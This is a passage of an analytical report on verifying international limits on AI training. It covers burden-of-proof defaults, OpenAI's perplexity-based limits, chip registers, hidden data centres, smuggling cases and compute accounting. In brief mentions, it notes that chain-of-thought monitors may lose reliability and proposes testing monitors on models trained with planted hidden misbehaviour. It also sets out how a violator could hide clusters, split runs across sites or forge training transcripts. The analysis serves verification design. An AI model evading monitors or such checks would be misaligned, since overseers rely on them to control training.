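| 1.64 × limit | 50% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2.7 × limit | 95% | Almost none |

A government that planned a violation at 1.3 times the limit would have a 78% chance of getting away with it. At exactly the limit, neither side could prove its case in nine disputes out of ten.

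A stricter standard protects compliant developers better but also gives cheats more room. At 99% confidence, inspectors would have to measure twice the limit to find a violation. More precise measurement would leave cheats less room without weakening that protection. With an error of 0.1 instead of 0.3, which might be realistic if inspectors could see the developer's own records, a measurement 18% above the limit would be enough. Averaging two estimates of the same run would reduce the required excess from 64% to 42% if their errors were independent, but it would help less if both relied on the same guess about how efficiently the chips worked, because an error in that guess would affect both.

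The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each trained a model exactly at the limit in one year, and inspectors' errors were independent, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one would be about 40%. If the agreement binds each party only while the others comply, one false accusation could end it.

A drafter can allow for most of this by lowering the cap. If the parties want clear proof of a breach and a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^24 FLOP, they can set the cap at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But they have to decide this when they draft the clause. If a negotiator adds "clearly" to the finished text, the working limit rises by 64% even though the written cap stays the same.

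### Which side should win in doubt

For a quantity such as FLOP, the choice of default matters less than the threshold. Moving the burden of proof from one side to the other shifts the effective cap between 0.61 and 1.64 times the nominal cap, a factor of 2.7, while the proposed caps differ by factors of a thousand or more. If FLOP were the only thing the parties could dispute, the drafter should focus on the threshold first.

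The default matters more when the condition is safety, because neither side can prove anything in a much larger share of cases. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes how researchers disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He points out that a model is probably safe in some respect if it fails a test of that dangerous ability, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. It may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He would like tests that leave less room for argument, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people can make a bioweapon with a model's help.

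Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would have to prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. They concede that no developer can do this yet and would fall back on broader risk assessments. The UK's safety institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A strong model today therefore probably cannot be proved either safe or dangerous, so the default decides what happens to it. Moving the FLOP threshold only changes how many models are assessed.

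The default also determines who gains from delay. If training may continue during an inquiry, every week of delay helps the developer, which can finish the run before the inquiry ends if it has enough chips. Delay helps the accuser if training must stop. In a body that acts by consensus, like the council in the MIRI draft, the government that the default favours can keep it in place just by voting no.

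There are good reasons to make restraint the default. Developers hold nearly all the evidence, and they have a motive to keep quiet about it unless they must prove their case before continuing. A needless stop is also easier to correct than a mistaken decision to continue. The developer loses time and money but can start again. If a model is beyond human control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake, and even in a milder case somebody may steal or publish its parameters, which nobody can then take back.

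The case for the opposite default is stronger than supporters of a ban usually admit. If nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, "forbidden until shown safe" is in practice a ban with no end date, and a government that would refuse an open ban has no reason to accept an indirect one. According to Common Dreams, Amodei also rejects a halt because of the technology's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The second reason is weaker if those states are under the same limit and other countries can tell whether they are complying. A country that is behind could also use a default of restraint to delay the leader, by demanding more evidence each time the leader supplied some.

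When it is unclear whether a training run is allowed, halting it seems the better default, at least above a threshold that few developers have reached. Doubt would be a poor basis for penalties, however, because a party that imposes sanctions or leaves the agreement on mere suspicion does damage that is hard to undo. A drafter can let doubt halt a run but require clear proof before a party takes either of those steps. A mistaken halt would then leave a company with idle chips, and the treaty could compensate it.

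Arms control treaties already use different defaults for different steps. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote against it within twelve hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from a 51-member council.

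### OpenAI's "common limits" as a draft clause

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is about an industry standard, not a treaty, but the proposal has the structure of a conditional restraint clause: no developer shall train a model below a log-perplexity of X, measured on dataset D, until milestone M.

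Log-perplexity is the model's average error in predicting the next token:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on a sample of internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, the recent model gave it 47%, and a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range would give it about 50%. These differences seem small compared with the changes in ability that Pachocki associates with them.

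A fixed limit on perplexity, unlike one on FLOP, doesn't loosen when better pre-training algorithms let developers reach the same perplexity with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this point in a reaction from a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Perplexity also has an advantage over capability tests, because developers can watch it fall during training and stop a run before it crosses the limit.

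The measure is much harder to compare between companies. Perplexity is an average per token, and each company has its own tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Two models might predict the same file equally well, each with a total error of 760 units. If one company's tokeniser cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,100, the first model scores 0.76 and the second scores 0.69, which puts the second inside Pachocki's window although it is no better. A 3% difference in the number of tokens is enough to shift a score by the entire width of the window.

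Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, argues that this difference is large in practice. Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI staff members replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same score. But Davidmanheim objects that if a proposal is made in good faith, rivals should not have to explain why the rule needs correcting before it is fair to them.

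Even after correcting for tokens, scores still depend on the test text. A model trained mainly on code will do better on code than one trained on novels, and *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) lists the mix of data among the things that make scores hard to compare. Choosing the text is harder in an agreement between states, because China is unlikely to accept a test made up of one American company's private code. If that company, say OpenAI, published the code, developers could train on it, and the scores would lose their meaning. A neutral body could keep a secret test set, but developers would then have to give that body access to their models, which an inspector doesn't need in order to estimate FLOP.

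Under a limit, developers would also have reason to make their scores look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment under the post, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agrees that a developer could sabotage the score on a known dataset. Scores can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the measure does not always favour the more accurate model. A model that is right more often can score worse if it is very overconfident when it is wrong, so a limit might stop a weaker model and allow a stronger one.

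The most damaging objection is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which would mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. (Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.) A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have let most of that progress through, so a treaty that used this measure would need a separate limit on post-training.

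Pachocki acknowledges three other weaknesses. Companies use different data, which makes comparison difficult, although he believes they can work around this if they are open with each other. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest value it can reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so an error of 0.01 would matter more with each successive limit.

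The milestone is the least finished part of the proposal. Pachocki's only example is "the development of a successor to CoT monitors". Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors check the reasoning that a model writes down, and he expects the main current methods of auditing to become less reliable as models improve. He doesn't say how good the successor has to be or who would decide. He also doesn't propose a first limit, though he expects new abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70. Nobody could apply the clause as it stands, because X and M are blank and D is private.

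The idea behind the milestone is still better than "until it is safe", because whether a monitoring method works is a narrower question than whether a model is safe, and an agreement could define a test for it. For example, testers could train hidden misbehaviour into a set of models and require the monitor to find 95% of the cases while raising false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless ones. Inspectors from both countries could watch the test, which would give a numerical result. The result would not be conclusive, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises by itself. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. If he is right, negotiators would have to choose between a milestone too weak to show that resuming is safe and one that would keep the limit in force indefinitely.

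It would also matter who could see how close each company was to the limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other laboratories' figures are not available. Until they are, no competitor can tell whether a given limit would stop it or OpenAI first.

### The two outlines of 30 November

Eight days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both published further proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei also wants the government to be able to halt the development of models that have become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

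According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he considers two options for limits. The law could restrict the compute that companies use to improve their models, or it could require safeguards to match a model's capabilities. He prefers the second and would let a regulator set the capability levels. UA.News describes this option as a prohibition on training and deploying models above a certain level without suitable safeguards. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) instead describes a power for the authorities to block training or deployment if a model falls short of the standards. Anyone turning the outline into law would have to choose between the two, because they set opposite defaults. A company that cannot show it has adequate safeguards must wait under a prohibition, but under a power to block it may go ahead until the regulator acts, and a slow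 or understaffed regulator may not act in time.

Amodei's most precise condition is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. The regulator could extend the period. The restriction depends on a date, so it can begin without anyone having to prove anything. Once the period ends, this use is allowed by default, so a regulator with doubts has to act before then. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days from the end of training. The drafter would still have to define "significantly more capable", and outsiders would find it hard to check what a company was doing with its own model. But two governments could at least agree on when the period ended, which they could not do for a scientific consensus.

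Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to let that limit rise as safety methods improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a series of thresholds, with safeguards required before systems cross each one. UA.News gives a fuller account, in which a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks of the next level before moving up. The initial test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI offers perplexity as the nearest thing to a measure of a model's intelligence.

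This puts the burden on the developer and makes restraint the default, which is stricter than giving the government power to intervene. But UA.News points out that Altman and Brockman do not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company could therefore judge its own evidence. Amodei provides for a judge but does not set the thresholds. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a concrete alternative.

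Neither outline could simply become a treaty, since both assume either one government with power over the companies or companies that restrain themselves. A clause between two states that answered all four questions might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

1. No party shall permit a training run above 10^25 FLOP until the joint panel has certified that a monitoring method passes the test in the annex.
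2. The panel shall decide within 90 days of receiving a developer's evidence. If it does not, the prohibition continues and the developer may submit further evidence.
3. If inspectors measure a run above the limit, the party shall halt it while they investigate.
4. No party shall suspend its own obligations unless the measured size exceeds 1.64 times the limit.

Under the third paragraph, a developer exactly at the limit would face a halt half the time, so cautious developers would stay well below it. A violator might still aim for 1.5 times the limit, expecting to lose a few weeks at worst. The weakest point is the panel. If each government appoints half its members, the government that is behind can keep the prohibition in force by rejecting every test result. The drafters could reduce that risk by letting the test result lift the prohibition automatically, but they would be trusting the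 test completely.

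## Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors can measure a training run only on chips they know about, so a government that wanted to break a limit would try to use hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task of preventing violations into stopping forbidden use of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals into these categories and found that the proposals focus mostly on known chips. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain no measures for finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these tasks to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

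### The first declaration

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where they exist, and the links between the chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and get approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Without that rule, a company with a million chips could falsely report that 50,000 had failed and keep running them somewhere else.

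Under an appendix to the draft, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, which could be used to break a limit fastest. But it also gives owners of smaller clusters time to hide them, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

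Governments can check the declarations against the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and of server makers such as Dell. Foreign inspectors could examine samples of the same records. This may work even against a secret state project, because the project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point. It works less well when the cheating government controls the seller.

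Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

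Ownership records don't show where chips are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites that Epoch could confirm from public sources, accounts for 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million chips unaccounted for as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, which assumes that the known owners are honest. But a government could take chips from a company whose holdings are on record and tell the company to keep reporting them. Inspectors would discover that the chips were missing only by counting those on site.

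### Why new chips are easier to control

Making a new AI chip depends on very few companies. ASML supplies the lithography machines, and TSMC runs the factories and dominates the packaging step that joins the processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data.

Inspectors can use this concentration to check production figures against each other. An H100, for example, contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a packaging plant received a million stacks and built only H100s, it should have produced about 200,000 chips, minus rejects and unused stock. A plant that reported 150,000 chips would have to account for the remaining 250,000 stacks.

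Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing, packaging and server assembly to its installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, but not to outsiders. Selling the machines that make chips would need the consent of the whole executive council, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent any government from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

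Koopmanschap and Barten judge these controls technically sufficient today, since governments could halt chip production altogether in the worst case. They argue that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips because such a factory is too large and complex. Even if smaller factories became good enough, they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

This argument depends on inspectors having access to every country that makes AI chips. China is developing its own supply chain, which American, Dutch and Taiwanese authorities cannot inspect without China's permission. With that permission, China's factories may be as easy to count as TSMC's.

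Chips that have already left the factory are harder to control because they could be almost anywhere. But once inspectors are tracking all new production, the hidden stock can no longer grow, and it loses value as the chips age. States could therefore begin monitoring production before they agree on a cap, because inspectors may later have to search for any chips made without monitoring.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

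Cooling equipment is the main sign of a large data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. The chips fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but the site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In an American survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

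Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most unconcealed sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that their chances fall sharply for smaller sites. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The figure of 10,000 rests on one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Its detection limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. They do not say how many ordinary buildings the software mistook for data centres. In a search of a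 whole country, those mistakes would determine how many sites inspectors had to visit.

Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden data centres. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 MW, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every site with an unusually high load, including all aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. A cheating government could keep a site out of the records by generating its power there, or falsify the records if it controls the electricity company.

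Other methods are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Seismic sensors can pick up cooling machinery underground, but somebody has to place them nearby. Network monitoring would reveal little, because most of a training run's traffic stays inside the cluster. Inspectors can interview technicians and protect whistleblowers, though smaller sites employ fewer people who could talk.

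Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain and that little research exists on concealment. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and violations using consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

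The power limit will also become less useful as chips improve. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

### What a hidden cluster could do

A hidden cluster matters more the faster it could reach the limit. The table applies the hardware formula for a run's FLOP, with 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
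|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which makes their times two and a half times shorter.

Satellite searches do little to enforce the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce with satellites. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach it, and by then the chips would be badly out of date. A site with 100,000 chips would be much faster but difficult to hide. It is less clear how well satellite searches would work for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, since 10,000 well-hidden chips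 could reach it within a year.

MIRI's draft makes any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to catch a three-day training run while it was happening. They could look for the site while the violator was building it and for as long as the chips stayed there. But this helps only if the other parties are willing to respond to an undeclared cluster as firmly as they would to a forbidden run.

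The same arithmetic shows how complete a chip register has to be. The table below compares the number of chips that could reach each limit in 90 days with the world's 20.2 million chips, treating each chip as one H100-equivalent for simplicity.

| Limit | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% |
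| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 1.6% |

A register that covered 99% of all chips would still leave out about 200,000. If one violator held all of them, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, most of whom had lost track of them or wanted to avoid paperwork. But no register is likely to be complete enough to rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, since a violator would need to hide only a few hundred chips.

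### Spreading a run over many sites

A violator can spread its chips across several sites, but the slower links between them delay the exchange of results at every training step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the corrections to the parameters take up about 100 gigabytes even when compressed to 8 bits each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 80 seconds to send them. If the computation in each step took ten seconds, the chips would spend almost 90% of their time waiting.

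Developers can avoid most of this delay by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then exchange their accumulated changes, average them and continue from the result. If they did this every half hour, the same 80-second transfer would take up only about 4% of the time. Each site would need enough memory for a full copy of the model and the data used to update it, which about 20 H100s would provide for a model of this size. The main drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same number of FLOP, especially when there are many sites.

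The method has worked in experiments at a moderate scale. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. The chips reached between 36% and 41% of their rated speed, about the same as the 40% assumed above. By the usual formula, the run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' machines connected over the internet. That run took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half of the MIRI cap but about an eightieth of the compute used for Llama 3.1. These experiments therefore do not show that the method would work well at 10^26 FLOP.

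In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Developers currently prefer a few large data centres, but a government breaking an agreement would have good reason to use many small ones. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would have the same capacity as one site of 100,000, and each would draw only about 5 MW. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

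Dividing the chips also has risks for the violator, because each site needs staff, equipment and a power supply. If inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering any one site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the twenty. They might then learn about the others from its staff, records or network connections.

The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, but five such clusters, linked over the internet, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year. It forbids owners to link exempt clusters this way, but because owners don't have to register them, inspectors would have to find the links by other means. The draft would have governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these chips. Requiring owners to register every chip of this class would be safer but more intrusive.

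### What smuggling shows

US export controls are the nearest real test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had reached China illegally. Nvidia said in October that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

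MIRI's range of 100,000 to a million chips, about 0.5% to 5% of the world's present stock, is too wide to support precise conclusions. Even the lower end is worrying, because a single violator could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with 0.16% of the stock. However, smuggled chips go to many buyers, and a government would first have to gather or connect them.

On 1 October American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers needed no export licence, and then used freight companies to send the servers on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). They say the Chinese government was among the buyers. One order, for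 27 servers with H100 chips, cost about $7.6 million. If all the servers had cost the same and held eight H100s each, as is common, $300 million would have bought around 8,500 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks. The true capacity was probably lower, since some of the chips were older A100s.

Timing is the more serious weakness. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, about two years before the arrest. That may be soon enough to punish a smuggler, but under a compute limit, a cluster of this size would have finished a forbidden training run long before the proof arrived.

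In a larger case, prosecutors in March charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. The founder has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment described how he helped set up dummy servers for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

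Inspectors for a compute agreement would therefore have to do more than count boxes. They could compare serial numbers with the factory's records and have randomly chosen servers run a test that only the declared chips could finish in time. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China, so smuggling is not confined to old models or American sellers.

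In one respect, chips are harder to track under export controls than they would be under an agreement, because China has no duty to help enforce American law. As a party to a compute limit, it would have to search for chips on its own territory and admit inspectors. But a government that chose to cheat could protect a secret project much better than smugglers can protect their shipments, using measures such as guarded sites and false official records.

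### How far location verification has come

Inspectors can verify a chip's location by visiting it or by having the chip report its position. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspections could begin immediately, while remote reports would spare inspectors from entering every data centre. In the usual design, servers at known places send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

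The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If someone extracts the key, another machine can answer from the approved location while the real chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem. The method is also too imprecise for some borders. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are so close that ordinary network delays could hide which city a chip is in.

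American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that nothing was in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The bill as drafted would accept inspections, statements by companies or location signals. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, concluded in September that signals were the cheapest option.

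Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

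The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracker or an inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad, but not for chips that stay in the United States. China would be unlikely to accept a register with that exception, so an international agreement would need the same rules for chips in both countries.

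Location signals would help inspectors keep track of registered chips by letting them investigate any that stopped replying. The signals would not reveal an old, unregistered chip whose owner never installed the software, or show who was using a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A location check would find those chips where their owners had said they were.

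## Checking what declared chips are used for

A government could declare all its chips and still use them to break a limit, by training a model on machines it said were serving customers. To rule this out, inspectors have to learn something about what the chips are computing. But a company's parameters and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and an army's queries to a model may be military secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell whether chips are training a large model while revealing little else.

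### How much chip time can go unexplained

Most proposals rely on what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator of a data centre keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check as many entries as they can, then calculate whether the unverified hours would be enough for a forbidden run. For example, over 90 days, a site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours to account for. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours.

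| Limit | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32% |

Inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the site's time under the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, and for a little over two-thirds of it under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

An accuracy of 99.7% is probably unachievable, because the length of a job depends on how well its software runs. An operator that claims 100 hours for work that better software would finish in 90 has ten hours to spare. Over 90 days, a 10% surplus at this site would provide 3 × 10^25 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists estimating the best achievable utilisation among the problems that need more research. The paper also limits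 its analysis to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would pass 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its methods are not meant to enforce a cap as low as 10^24.

### Logged snapshots and re-run training

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed the best-known way of checking the register. The Chinchilla in the title is a DeepMind language model.

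1. From time to time, software built into each chip logs a hash of the parameters in the chip's memory. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who has the file can check that it matches, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in the order used, the settings, and saved copies of the model at many points along the way.
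3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. For each hash, the developer has to produce the saved copy it came from and the transcript to which that copy belongs.
4. Inspectors re-run a few randomly chosen stretches of the transcript, to check that training from one saved copy really leads to the next.

If the scheme works, it shows that the sampled chips were doing declared training when they made their logs, and how large the declared run was. The inspectors can do the re-running in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak anything, and only the result has to leave the building. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". It would also need to be fairly large, since re-running 1% of Llama 3.1's training would take 1,000 H100s about 13 days.

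A cheater could try to forge a training transcript, using data and code designed to pass a partial re-run even though the real training was different. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open problem.

Even an honest re-run may not match exactly. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that these small differences can accumulate over a training run until the parameters differ. Inspectors then have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, avoided this problem for inference by recomputing models' outputs bit for bit, even on different types of Nvidia chip. The method requires operators to log the necessary information, and the tests did not cover training.

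### How many chips to sample

If a run uses a share f of an operator's chips and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to an operator with a million H100s.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of a hit with 100 samples | Chance of a hit with 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
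|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 7 hours | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 3 days | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 29 days | 10% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 290 days | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |

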